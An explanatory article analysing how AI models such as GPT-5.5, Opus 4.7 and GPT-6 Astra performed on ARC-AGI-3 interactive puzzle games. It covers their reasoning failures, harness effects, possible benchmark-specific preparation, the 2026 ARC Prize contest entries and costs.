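GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the models' reasoning across 160 runs with the right strategy for each public game. Staff wrote out the strategies, had AI coding tools make the comparisons, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but couldn't build a theory of the game from it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one action rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another action pour paint, but it never put the two together. This failure of recombination occurred even though the model was reasoning in writing.

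Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted moves on that theory. Chollet's "memorize, fetch, apply" account predicts such errors, because a model with no suitable program would fetch the nearest one it has.

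Winning a level didn't always help with the next one. In a game about pushing and matching shapes, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win despite this mistake. On the second level, the model kept using the theory and clicked on one target after another without success.

Forgetting may have contributed to these failures. In a game about reflections, Opus 4.7 discovered on move 227 that the mirror line could be moved, then turned to rules about punching holes. By then, most of its earlier screens had probably dropped out of the 42-screen window. But limited memory can't explain why Opus failed to connect two observations made two moves apart, or why GPT-5.5 mistook a game with different rules for Breakout, so at least some of these failures were failures to adapt.

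### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

Five months after the launch, models played very differently. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra went further in September and invented a compact notation for its notes. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the mechanisms' colours. Other notes matched each control to its place on the screen or recorded the turn number, the player's position and the direction it faced.

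The prompt contains nothing about mechanisms or lengths, so Astra had to work out what there was to record before it could write any of this. It also used the notation to combine the effects of several actions into a plan, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with the bucket.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its software together.

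The Provider Adapter harness has no added tools of this kind, and with it Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. Before the launch, the foundation expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could finish. It now says that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

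The comparison favours Astra in one way, because the score counts moves but not thinking. Astra could reason at length before each move, while people typically spent seven or eight minutes on a whole game. The foundation paid people $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to avoid pressing a button just to see what it did. The 96% therefore shows that Astra needed little experience of a game to learn it, but not that it learned with less effort than people did.

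Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort are more puzzling. The costs below are ARC Prize's totals divided by the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost per game | Provider Adapter harness | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
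| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with private reasoning set to "none" as with it set to "low". One possible explanation is that at "none" it reasoned in its visible reply, which carries over to the next move, while at "low" it did some of that reasoning in private and lost it. The other harness keeps private reasoning, and there "low" scored slightly higher than "none", as we would expect if this explanation is right. ARC Prize has not tested the explanation directly.

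Even at "none", where it scored 96.7%, Astra could write notes, see the results of its moves and revise its ideas over a whole game. This is test-time adaptation without a separate reasoning stage, not static inference, so the score does not change the case for the middle reading.

### Signs of preparation

In January 2026, when the best models were solving most of ARC-AGI-1 and about half of ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning still depends on a model's existing knowledge. They say reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the subject well and there is a way to check whether an answer is right. They say people can reason well without such coverage.

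They think both conditions came to hold for ARC itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could bring this about. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, which might leave the model with little need to adapt.

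The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but its published evidence is thin, consisting mainly of Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour names. Those names have been online with the public puzzles for years, so a model could learn them without practising on artificial puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether any overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

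Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, provides better evidence because developers were less likely to be aiming at it. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular genre. Opus 5 was also developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, though Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on that test.

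Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one unusual game may mean little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing far worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Preparation is still a plausible explanation for the difference in the size of the gains. But this evidence is about Opus 5 and may not apply to Astra, which scored twice as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness.

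### What hidden games rule out

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers. It offers less protection against training on similar tasks, especially when the public and private tasks come from the same pool, as they do in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, training on the public games, or on close imitations of them, should help much less. But a developer could still write thousands of games about pushing, mirroring and matching, and some would share mechanics with the hidden set by chance.

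The foundation also tried to make the games differ from one another. It rejected a pair as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this rule is very lenient. Let A and B be the lengths of the shortest programs that solve each game alone. A program that solves both games must be at least as long as the longer of these, so it can't be shorter than their average, (A + B)/2, which is the cutoff for rejection. Even two identical games would only just be rejected, and games that share most of their mechanics would pass. The novelty of the hidden games therefore depends mostly on the designers' judgement.

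The gap between the two harnesses is better evidence that Astra learned during play. Astra had the same training and played the same hidden games in both cases, but its best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. If training had already given Astra the rules of these games, losing its earlier reasoning should have lowered its score much less. Some of the drop may have come from forgetting plans or positions rather than rules, so the gap doesn't measure learning exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled with retained reasoning and compaction, which supports the same conclusion.

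Astra may still have trained on many games and learned from them how to investigate a new one. That preparation would have taught it to adapt, as varied practice did for the regression networks and for Lake and Baroni's network. A system prepared this way can still fail when a game needs a method that its training never required, and the Witness results suggest that Opus 5 had such limits.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the amount of preparation matters even if the adaptation is real. OpenAI has not published how many games Astra trained on, so nobody outside the company can account for that preparation.

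### The 2026 contest

Contest entries give a clearer view of preparation because winners must publish their code. The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the 2025 winner had scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not look anything up or call a larger model. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody has won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

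The paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors for a method that addresses the memory problem. Fox's team stores everything the model has seen and done, rather than dropping the oldest screens, and the model writes code to search that record. For example, it could look up every time it pressed a certain button, even hundreds of moves ago, and compare the screens before and after. Fox had also worked on the earlier Duke harness, which let a model retrieve and transform its history with Python code. With that harness, a model solved the three public games the harness was built on in about as many moves as people needed.

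This method gives the model a searchable record of its own experience, but no rules for any game. The model still has to decide what to look for and work out what the results imply. It therefore does most of the adapting, though people had to recognise that it needed such a record.

Frieder describes another high-scoring system in more detail. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model from China with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, far more than the contest's machines can hold. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the smaller model to behave like the original.

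For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the output grids. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent makes a few moves at a time to test a guess. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can still read after the text has left its context. This may help with the mistake Opus 4.7 made in the shape-pushing game, because the agent can revisit a guess it had recorded as confirmed in light of later evidence.

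The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. However, its instructions and file structure were designed for these contests, and one selected entry in each track used weights improved by reinforcement learning. *ARC-AGI-3* calls such preparation domain-specific overfitting when it consists of training on lookalike games or writing ARC strategies into the harness, and excludes systems prepared that way from the official leaderboard. The contest therefore shows that a system with frozen weights can learn hidden games when people have built it for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how a general model would handle a kind of task nobody had anticipated.

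A model doesn't need broad knowledge to reason well enough for a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another entry, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is above the previous year's winning score, although on a different set of puzzles. A network this small can't have absorbed much of the internet. Broad knowledge may still be necessary for a score of 90%.

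### Cost, and what people made of the results

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra's cheapest run cost $315 per game, about 18 times as much as a successful human attempt. If half of all human attempts succeed, paying for the failures too raises the cost to about $31 per finished game, and Astra's cost is about ten times that. Astra's costs generally fell as its reasoning effort rose, probably because more reasoning leads to fewer wasted moves.

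The cost of reaching a given score is falling very quickly. GPT-5.5's run had cost about $10,000 and scored 0.43%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Frieder's system played its games in nine hours on a single graphics processor. At a rental price of a few dollars an hour, that is less than a dollar per game, well below what people were paid, but it excludes the cost of developing the system and training the model.

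In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It said Astra had made meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call it a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is often not the case outside games.

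In December, the organisers connected the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests with the year's mathematical results, including proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the breakdown of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The models can't have memorised these proofs, which didn't exist before. But mathematics meets both of Chollet and colleagues' conditions, because it has a vast literature and software can check proofs. The results are therefore compatible with the view that AI reasoning is strongest where knowledge coverage is good, and they also show that good coverage can lead to answers well beyond anything in the training data.

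The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Inventing new ideas isn't easy for ordinary people, so the choice of subject suggests that tasks of the kind Chollet described are getting harder to find, at least among puzzles and games.
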